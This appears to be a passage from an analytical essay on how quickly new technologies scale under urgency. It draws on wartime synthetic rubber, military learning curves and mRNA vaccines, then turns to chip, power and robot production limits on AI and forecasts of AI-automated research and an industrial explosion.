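The shortest formative phase in Bento and Wilson's sample was four years, for an oil-refining method that had wartime support. Wars and epidemics can speed up an invention because demand rises suddenly and sharply, and governments respond by changing the terms on which firms work. How much time this saves depends on what was causing the delay.

### What mobilization changes

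| Measure | Delay it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed purchases | Firms doubt that they can sell the product, or a cheaper one already does the job | Penicillin: the US government bought from any company able to make it |
| Public money for plants | Firms will not risk the cost of a factory | Synthetic rubber: the US government paid for 51 plants |
| Priority for materials | Builders wait for steel, valves and pumps | Synthetic rubber: the plants usually came ahead of other users |
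| Shared know-how | Each firm has to solve the same problems | The magnetron: American companies copied a British tube |
| Parallel bets | Work stops if the chosen method fails | Synthetic rubber: some plants started from alcohol, others from petroleum |
| Relaxed rules | Firms wait for permission | Covid-19 vaccines: regulators sped up trials and approval |

Guaranteed purchases and public money help most when firms know how to make something but doubt that it will pay. Giving some buyers priority for steel shifts the shortage to others, because it doesn't add to the supply. Sharing technology can also weaken the incentive to improve it. In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, Solo (1959) argues that the wartime patent agreements left rubber companies with almost no reason to develop the shared technology further. Governments cannot order firms to share knowledge that nobody has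 yet, but funding several approaches at once lets more people look for it.

### Output before and after a shock

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares output growth before and after six demand shocks. It expresses growth as a yearly multiplier, so 1.25 means that output rises 25 percent a year. The last two columns are calculated from the report's figures.

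| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
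| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiplied the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, and they use this range to forecast robot production. Rubber is well above the range, probably because it started from almost nothing. Drones are below it, but that row is hard to interpret because 32 percent annual growth seems too low for these drones, whose production they say went from artisan workshops to more than two million a year. The row may describe drones of all kinds, whose output they estimate has recently doubled every 33 months.

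Because growth compounds, a ratio of 1.4 leaves output 2.7 times as high after three years as the old trend would have, while a ratio of 2.2 leaves it almost 11 times as high. The ratio depends heavily on how fast output was growing before the shock. American tank output was already more than doubling every year, so its ratio is modest even though only rubber grew faster afterward. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide to robots.

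### Synthetic rubber before the war

Synthetic rubber had the highest growth rate in the table. Denain and Rivière still count four years to build the industry, even though the basic research was decades old. By 1938 German companies had made considerable progress in using a synthetic rubber called Buna S in tires. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patent rights through a research agreement with the German chemical company IG Farben. But natural rubber was cheap, and synthetics made up less than 1 percent of American rubber consumption in 1941, according to American Affairs.

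In early 1942 Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) shows that many officials had expected this. Most of the dates below come from the working-paper version (Field 2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Standard Oil begins talks with military supply officials |
| November 1940 | Defense officials propose plants to make 100,000 tons a year |
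| February 1941 | Jesse Jones, who controls federal lending, cancels the program |
| May 1941 | Jones agrees to 40,000 tons a year |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor. Nobody has started building a butadiene plant |
| January to April 1942 | The target rises from 400,000 to 800,000 tons a year |
| February 1943 | The first plant making butadiene from alcohol opens |
| April 1943 | The first plant making it from petroleum opens |
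| February 1944 | The largest petroleum plant opens |

Jones doubted that the country would lose its supply and did not want to waste public money. Hesitation, rather than any technical problem, therefore accounted for most of the 14 months between the first proposal and the first large target. The first alcohol plant opened 13 months later, and the largest petroleum plant opened a year after that.

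### Alcohol, petroleum and the missed target

Styrene was already a commercial product, but butadiene had no other use, so hardly anyone in the United States had experience making it. Standard Oil planned to make it from petroleum, using processes nobody had tried on a large scale. The Soviet Union was already making butadiene from grain alcohol. American officials believed they had no alcohol to spare until Senate hearings in the spring of 1942 drew attention to unused distilling capacity. Jones told investigators that summer that he had thought alcohol was only for drinking.

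| Year | Buna S output, in tons | Share of butadiene from alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 4,000 | |
| 1943 | 182,000 | 82% |
| 1944 | 670,000 | 65% |
| 1945 | 756,000 | |

The committee President Roosevelt appointed to review the program had called for 450,000 tons of Buna S in 1943, and producers made about 40 percent of that. The alcohol plants were simpler, and some ran at more than twice their rated capacity. The petroleum plants had trouble with their new processes and competed with aviation gasoline production for refinery gases, equipment and workers. Solo thinks the shortfall did little harm only because the Allies put off invading France until 1944.

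Solo also calculates that another 163,000 tons of alcohol capacity could have replaced all 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity, and calls nearly all of the petroleum investment a waste for the war effort. That judgment is a little harsh, because petroleum became the cheaper source after the war and having two methods protected the program if one failed. But officials chose the riskier method first, even though critics were pointing to the foreign experience with alcohol.

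By 1944 the supply of butadiene no longer limited output. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for almost every product, and large truck tires and aircraft tires had to be made entirely of natural rubber. Officials had told the review committee that natural rubber would make up 10 percent or less of the total, but at the end of the war it made up about 30 percent. Blends also took up to a third more labor to process. Factories did not have enough machinery to mix the rubber from January to August 1944. They then ran short of workers, and in early 1945 they ran short of carbon black, a powder used in making tires.

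Stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled in the first half of 1944 because factories could not use it fast enough. The country's stock of natural rubber fell from 634,000 tons in April 1942 to 94,000 at the end of 1944. If natural rubber made up 30 percent of the rubber used, that was enough for about five months of production at the 1944 rate, not counting new imports.

### Did larger orders make weapons cheaper?

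Wartime orders are a better test of learning curves than peacetime data, in which output and time usually rise together. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production, which rose steeply, leveled off and then fell according to the needs of the battlefield. Their model is:

cost = starting cost × experience^(−b) × e^(−a × time)

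Experience is cumulative output, b measures its effect on cost, and a measures how fast costs fall regardless of output. For example, monthly production of one Ford armored car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling.

The study used three sets of data: monthly labor hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and price indices for ten categories of military contracts. On average, experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If a product's cost halved, experience alone would have cut it by about 29 percent, and so would the time trend alone.

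Products varied widely around the average, and the costs of some hardly fell with experience. Lafond and his coauthors also had to estimate how much firms had made before the war. "Experience" in their model includes anything that grows with output, such as research or new machinery, so the result does not show that practice on the factory floor lowered costs. The time trend might also have been different in peacetime, because the war led companies to share methods. Mobilization could therefore have caused more of the fall in costs than the half that Lafond and his coauthors attribute to experience.

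A further problem is that the government may have given more orders to plants that were already improving. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found signs of this in the aircraft industry, where the production lines that had made the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. Lafond and his coauthors accept that repeat orders could affect their results for individual firms, though this matters less for their data on whole categories of weapons.

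Ilzetzki's solution relies on the fact that the armed forces chose between bombers and fighters mainly for strategic reasons, even though they might choose a particular bomber plant because it was efficient. He therefore predicted the demand on each production line from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at other plants. His data cover 61 plants making 83 models. When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1 percent, the line's productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year, compared with other lines.

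The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had been using their capacity most heavily at the start. These plants had more to gain from better methods because they could not easily add shifts. They outsourced more work, and Ilzetzki finds suggestive evidence that they were quicker to replace custom building with production lines. Running machines for longer does not seem to explain the gains, because the industry's capacity use peaked at the end of 1942 and then declined as productivity rose.

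If the result held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26 percent more productive but would still need almost 60 percent more labor and floor space. The study compares plants within a single industry, so it cannot measure the war's effect on productivity as a whole. Plants running near capacity may also have differed in other ways, such as having better managers.

### Covid-19 vaccines

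Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The companies designed and tested the vaccine in those 11 months, but much of the science behind it was far older.

The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to make a protein from the virus's surface, which trains the immune system to recognize the virus. The body quickly destroys foreign mRNA, and cells do not readily absorb it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era*, explain that researchers had spent decades learning to stabilize mRNA and to make lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that protect it and carry it into cells. A drug launched in 2018 already used such particles. Work on two related coronaviruses,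 SARS and MERS, had also shown how to stabilize the surface protein, which saved several months in 2020.

Urgency shortened the later stages. Regulators accelerated the trials, and a US government program, Operation Warp Speed, supported manufacturing and distribution. Dozens of companies worked on vaccines at the same time, and by late March 2021, 13 were approved and 58 were in development. The mRNA vaccines were also easier to scale up than many older types, which require growing large quantities of cells.

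Even so, most of the increase in production came after authorization. Pfizer and BioNTech made tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and about three billion in 2021. The lag until most adults were vaccinated was well over a year in rich countries and longer in many poor countries.

### What urgency did not shorten

Some processes take a minimum amount of time that money cannot shorten. Guayule, a shrub that grows in Mexico and the American Southwest, contains natural rubber. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of it in case war cut off rubber imports, but nothing came of his report. Congress finally funded a guayule program in March 1942 and raised its acreage limit to 500,000 that October. The plants take four years to mature, and farmers soon wanted their land back for more profitable crops. They plowed most of the guayule under before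 it could produce much rubber.

The wartime emergency also left some scientific problems unsolved. Chemists could not find a practical way to synthesize penicillin, and they did not develop a synthetic rubber that could replace natural rubber in aircraft tires.

Attempts to avoid construction delays sometimes made them worse. In February 1942 officials asked for a "quick butadiene" program that would convert existing refinery equipment. Work began almost a year later, when most refineries were busy. Much of the secondhand equipment proved unsuitable, and the companies had to shut down plants to replace it. The government's rubber office later called it "false economy."

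Workers also needed time to learn. Field argues that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because manufacturers switched from goods they knew well to goods they had little experience making. This is compatible with the falling costs that Lafond and Ilzetzki found. Each new product can become cheaper to make with practice while average productivity across all factories falls, because so many of them have switched to unfamiliar products.

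### Choosing what already nearly works

In emergencies, governments tend to support inventions that are already close to working. The magnetron and penicillin had both worked on a small scale before governments pushed them into production, and all six cases in Epoch's table are goods that someone had made before the shock. The same urgency would probably shorten the lag much less for an invention chosen at random.

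The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. The rubber program called for 60,000 tons of another synthetic, butyl, in 1943 but produced only 1,373. CureVac's mRNA vaccine was in late-stage trials in March 2021, but it proved too weak and never reached the market. Many people promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. Later trials found no benefit, and the demand caused shortages for people with lupus who depended on it. A fair estimate of what urgency achieves must include everything governments rushed, and none of these studies starts from such a list.

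### What the speed cost

Car makers converted their factories to military vehicles, so some of the growth in tank output came from making fewer civilian cars. The rubber program took boilers, valves, pumps and stainless steel that other war programs needed. To save tires, the government imposed a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and rationed gasoline nationwide, although the country as a whole had plenty of petroleum. Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee wanted drivers to average no more than 5,000 miles a year.

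Solo adds that each additional ton of rubber was worth less as output grew. The first 200,000 tons a year might have been vital to the war effort, while the 800,000th ton might have contributed nothing. He blames the committee for treating the whole program as equally necessary.

Field estimates that the synthetic rubber plants cost about $700 million to build and $1.46 billion to run for two years. Buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, a little over a third as much. This assumes that the United States could have bought an extra 1.34 million tons, more than its total imports in 1941, without raising the price. Field thinks it could, because the plantations had a lot of spare capacity. Even if the price had doubled, the stockpile would have cost about $1.4 billion, well below the $2.2 billion for the synthetic program. But the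 government would have had to start buying years earlier, and stored rubber lasts only three to five years.

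## Software AI: instant copying, limited chips and electricity

The American rubber program had to build dozens of plants before it could make rubber in quantity, but an AI company can copy a finished model almost instantly. The model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at 500 gigabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send them in 40 seconds. Every copy works as well as the original, so copying avoids the low yields that held back penicillin and the transistor.

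### From a finished model to a billion users

To release a new model, the developer loads its weights onto chips that are already running older models, then offers it through an app people already have. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in late 2025. Both companies took years to build these audiences, but a new model can reach them within days.

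A developer may delay the release of a model that behaves badly in safety tests, and more chips would do little to shorten that delay.

Even the cavity magnetron, the fastest of the historical cases, took 13 months to enter use at sea. A finished AI model can reach far more people in weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because a finished model is closer to a factory-ready design than to a first laboratory device.

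### How many chips the copies need

Each copy needs chips to run on. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations:

chips needed = users × tokens per user per day × operations per token ÷ (86,400 × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a billion people each use 10,000 tokens a day, each token takes 2×10¹¹ operations, and each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Meeting that demand would take about 58,000 chips running continuously through the 86,400 seconds in a day.

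These assumptions are reasonable but uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 used between 1×10¹¹ and 6×10¹¹ operations per token. Its other figures imply about 2.4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second for an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. With the highest number of operations per token and this lower speed, the example would need about 290,000 chips. That is still only about a sixth of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

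Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. The table compares the two for a billion users, at 1,000 watts per chip.

| Use | Tokens per person per day | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10,000 | 58,000 | 58 megawatts |
| Agents | 10 million | 58 million | 58 gigawatts |

Some people already use agents this heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per employee per day, counting text the models read as well as text they wrote. But the five largest chip designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

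The figure of 58 million depends heavily on the model and the chip. Epoch AI also calculated how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6. For long requests like those agents make, its figures imply that a billion heavy users would need about 6 million of those chips. Its calculation accounts for memory speed, which the formula above leaves out. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the weights and a record of the conversation from memory, and its arithmetic circuits may have to wait for that data. Neither calculation accounts for busy hours, when a company needs more chips than its daily average.

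Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. In November Epoch AI found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is still well below tenfold.

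### Why chip production lags behind orders

A chip designer such as Nvidia depends on several other industries. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production overtook electricity as the tightest limit on AI in 2026.

| Step | Main producers | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating the processor | TSMC in Taiwan, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Lines for the newest AI chips at or above planned capacity |
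| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Shortage that SK Hynix's chief executive said could last until 2030 |
| Packaging processor and memory together | Mostly TSMC | Tight but easing |

New processor factories take two to four years to build, and new memory factories also take years. Packaging capacity grew much faster, with TSMC's rising almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

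Packaging was the main constraint on AI chip output in 2023, but the constraint has since shifted. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of packaging and fast memory, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor wafers, so they could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. By 2026 AI demand had grown so much that, on some production lines, other buyers had little capacity left for AI chip designers to bid for.

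More spending cannot quickly increase the supply of AI chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for AI. Customers reserved all the output of a TSMC factory in Arizona before the company began to build it. Even chips from existing factories ship about 16 weeks after their processors are fabricated.

Manufacturers could have started expanding earlier, but TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. During the pandemic, customers had ordered more chips than they needed to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers were left with excess capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." Memory companies have particular reason for caution, since booms and busts have reduced the number of significant producers from more than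 20 in the 1990s to three. A similar fear kept Connaught Laboratories from building a penicillin plant in 1941.

The shortage has affected other products too. Fast memory for AI takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less wafer area for ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the phone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026.

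Production is still growing quickly by historical standards. The computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, almost as fast as American fighter production in the Second World War. Part of this growth comes from better chips, whose performance has improved about 1.6-fold a year. If that rate applies to recent shipments, the number of chips added each quarter has doubled only about every 18 months.

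### Data centers and power

OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Chips are becoming about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, but companies are adding them faster than efficiency improves, so total electricity use is still rising.

A data center needs a grid connection or its own generators, and either can take years to arrange. Many developers turn to gas turbines, which need heat-resistant blades much like those in jet engines. By 2025 the main makers of large turbines had order backlogs of several years.

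Power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named it as its main concern in late 2025. CNAS points out that the limits on power and chips interact. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to build factories, which is the waiting problem described earlier.

Local opposition causes further delay. Developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests, according to a report in The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion, much less than the five companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

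### China's shortage of chips

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. The United States and its allies also control exports of the equipment needed to make these chips, including the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, accounted for about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

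Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate for smuggled chips is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The shortage seems to limit how many copies Chinese companies can run more than how good their best models are. In May 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was the most capable model with downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that such models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can copy the weights, so companies with more chips can run Chinese models on a larger scale than their developers can.

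### More copies from the same chips

Better algorithms can let more copies run without new factories. If an improvement cuts the operations per token to a third, the 58,000 chips in the chat example can serve three billion people instead of one billion.

Most research measures a different gain, the fall in the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put this gain at about sixfold a year. An earlier study, also led by Ho, found threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A reader commented that this result depends mainly on a few models that had used unusually large amounts of computing for their ability. That objection seems fair, since it is easy to improve on an inefficient model.

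Models have also become cheaper to run, which does not automatically follow from cheaper training. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from better hardware rather than better algorithms.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that each year better algorithms have more than tripled the number of copies of a model that a given set of chips can run. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Together, these rates would multiply the number of copies by about ten each year. Supplying the thousandfold increase from chat to agents would then take three years, compared with almost six from new hardware alone. This assumes that users are satisfied with a fixed level of ability,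 but many will want better models, which may need more operations for each task.

Better algorithms also make models more capable. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithmic improvements, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

Progress from better algorithms is hard to separate from progress from more computing, because some algorithms help mainly when a developer has a lot of computing capacity. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Past gains in efficiency may therefore have depended partly on the growing supply of chips.

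### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

AI systems already do part of the work of improving algorithms. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They also estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if models matched top human researchers at today's running costs. That would take all the chips OpenAI now uses to serve customers, but even 1 percent of those chips could run far more AI researchers than the few thousand people who do this work at the leading companies.

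These researchers could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more researchers. But they would also need chips to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent.

People disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Additional researchers could help choose experiments more carefully, or work out from small ones how a large model will behave. Skeptics argue that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, so someone eventually has to run an expensive test.

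Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, then estimated the elasticity of substitution in two ways. The last row of the table uses the formula given earlier with equal weights.

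| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What research needs besides people | Computing capacity | Experiments close to the size of the largest models |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10, effectively zero |
| Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers and the same chips | About 330 times as much | No increase |

Computing became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing can easily replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they could not do without these experiments. Better algorithms would not remove the limit that chips place on experiments, because they improve the experiments and the largest models in the same proportion, so a full-size experiment would still take the same share of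 a company's chips.

The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The 90 percent estimate for OpenAI implies nine times as much computing for research as for training, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

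*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing. It concludes that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to computing capacity, so a slowdown in chip supply would also slow progress in AI capabilities. But its assumption already rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

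Other researchers find an acceleration more plausible, partly because they leave out this limit. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that each doubling of research effort would make algorithms more than twice as good. If nothing else limited it, AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations with fixed chips and staff. The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips for their experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments tightly limit progress.

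Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether an acceleration has already begun. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Index scores had risen 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain works out to 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit.

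The gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 9 percent and the gap almost disappears. But making staff faster does not speed up AI research as a whole by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labor and progress also depends on computing and data.

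AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labor and computing, then comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

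## Where AI depends on factories, experiments and reorganized work

A company with enough chips can run millions of copies of an AI model, but the copies cannot lift a box, grow a cell culture or rearrange a hospital's staff. For such work, AI depends on robots, experiments, official permission and changes in how people work.

### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, an older product with an established market, and output of those doubles only every eight years.

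If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, the first part to run short would probably be the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already plentiful enough for a large expansion. A typical humanoid is estimated to need six reducers of one kind and four of another, and the world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 level, and only if no other industry gets any reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower the limit to around 170,000.

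Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so the cap should rise. Factories also take time to build, usually 10 to 12 months in China (6 to 9 if rushed) and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million unlikely. These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million they get by applying wartime growth rates, because much of the first year would go into building capacity.

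Ten million robots operating around the clock would work as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers. If two billion people do physical work, that is about 2 percent of their hours, so robotics could be a huge industry and still do little of the world's manual labor.

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a more optimistic estimate, suggesting that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within about five years. The calculation is based on weight: car makers produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and a robot weighs 80 kilograms, so half of that capacity would be enough. But a billion humanoids of the kind Denain and Rivière describe would need 6 billion of the first type of reducer, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges that a component might become the bottleneck, and that without the car factories the expansion could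 take 17 years.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are in use.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is about what happens after that. It describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Phones with cameras and microphones let it watch the work and give each person advice. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving to manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
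2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots. Their number doubles in about a year at first, and faster as the technology improves.
3. Very small machines build other machines, and doubling takes days or weeks.

The tenfold gain seems too high. It assumes that AI could make average firms about as productive as the best ones, but the best firms also have better equipment and products, which advice cannot supply. The one-year doubling is based on American manufacturers, whose equipment and buildings are worth about twice what they produce in a year. At that rate they would need two years to reproduce their own capital, and the essay assumes that AI management would make this two to four times as fast. The third stage relies on a comparison with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, but nobody knows how to design machines that do the same. Forethought calls the essay a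 rough research note.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates in more detail how fast an economy without human workers could grow using the production methods of 2017. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can operate robots. By AGI he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

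His data are the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. With only one industry, the calculation would be:

growth per year = share of output reinvested × (output ÷ capital) − share of capital that wears out

Suppose $1.50 of capital produces $1 of output a year, after paying for materials, and 7 percent of the capital wears out each year. Reinvesting a fifth of the output gives growth of about 6 percent a year. Reinvesting all of it gives 60 percent, which doubles the economy in about 14 months. Today, reinvesting that much would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff the new factories, but robots remove that limit.

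Binder's fuller account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. In the table, plants run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Also delays in delivery and construction | 14 months |
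| Also people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 18 months. But the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase covers only part of the possible range.

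These growth rates apply to an economy that has already reorganized for growth, in which machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today. Growth is slower during the reorganization. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simplified version in which the country puts 13 percent of its output into the robot sector and the whole economy doubles in about five years. If it puts in only 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only seven years because a robot sector that starts 130 times smaller needs only about seven more doublings to catch up.

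The result depends mostly on the assumption that machines can do every task needed for production, including construction and repair. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labor. This argument assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task, and it covers only shortages of labor. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the slow expansion of chip production might be the real limit. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he had not yet examined them in detail. Even if chips are a small share of the cost, a shortage could still limit production, because every robot needs them and new chip factories take years to build.

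Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder makes a similar distinction when he writes that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that such a forecast may be correct.

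### Drugs still have to be tested in patients

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research: the share of the tasks it does, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025). His examples range from software design to cancer drugs. Software developers can often test a change in minutes, whereas drug developers have to wait for cells to grow, animals to react and patients to get better or worse.

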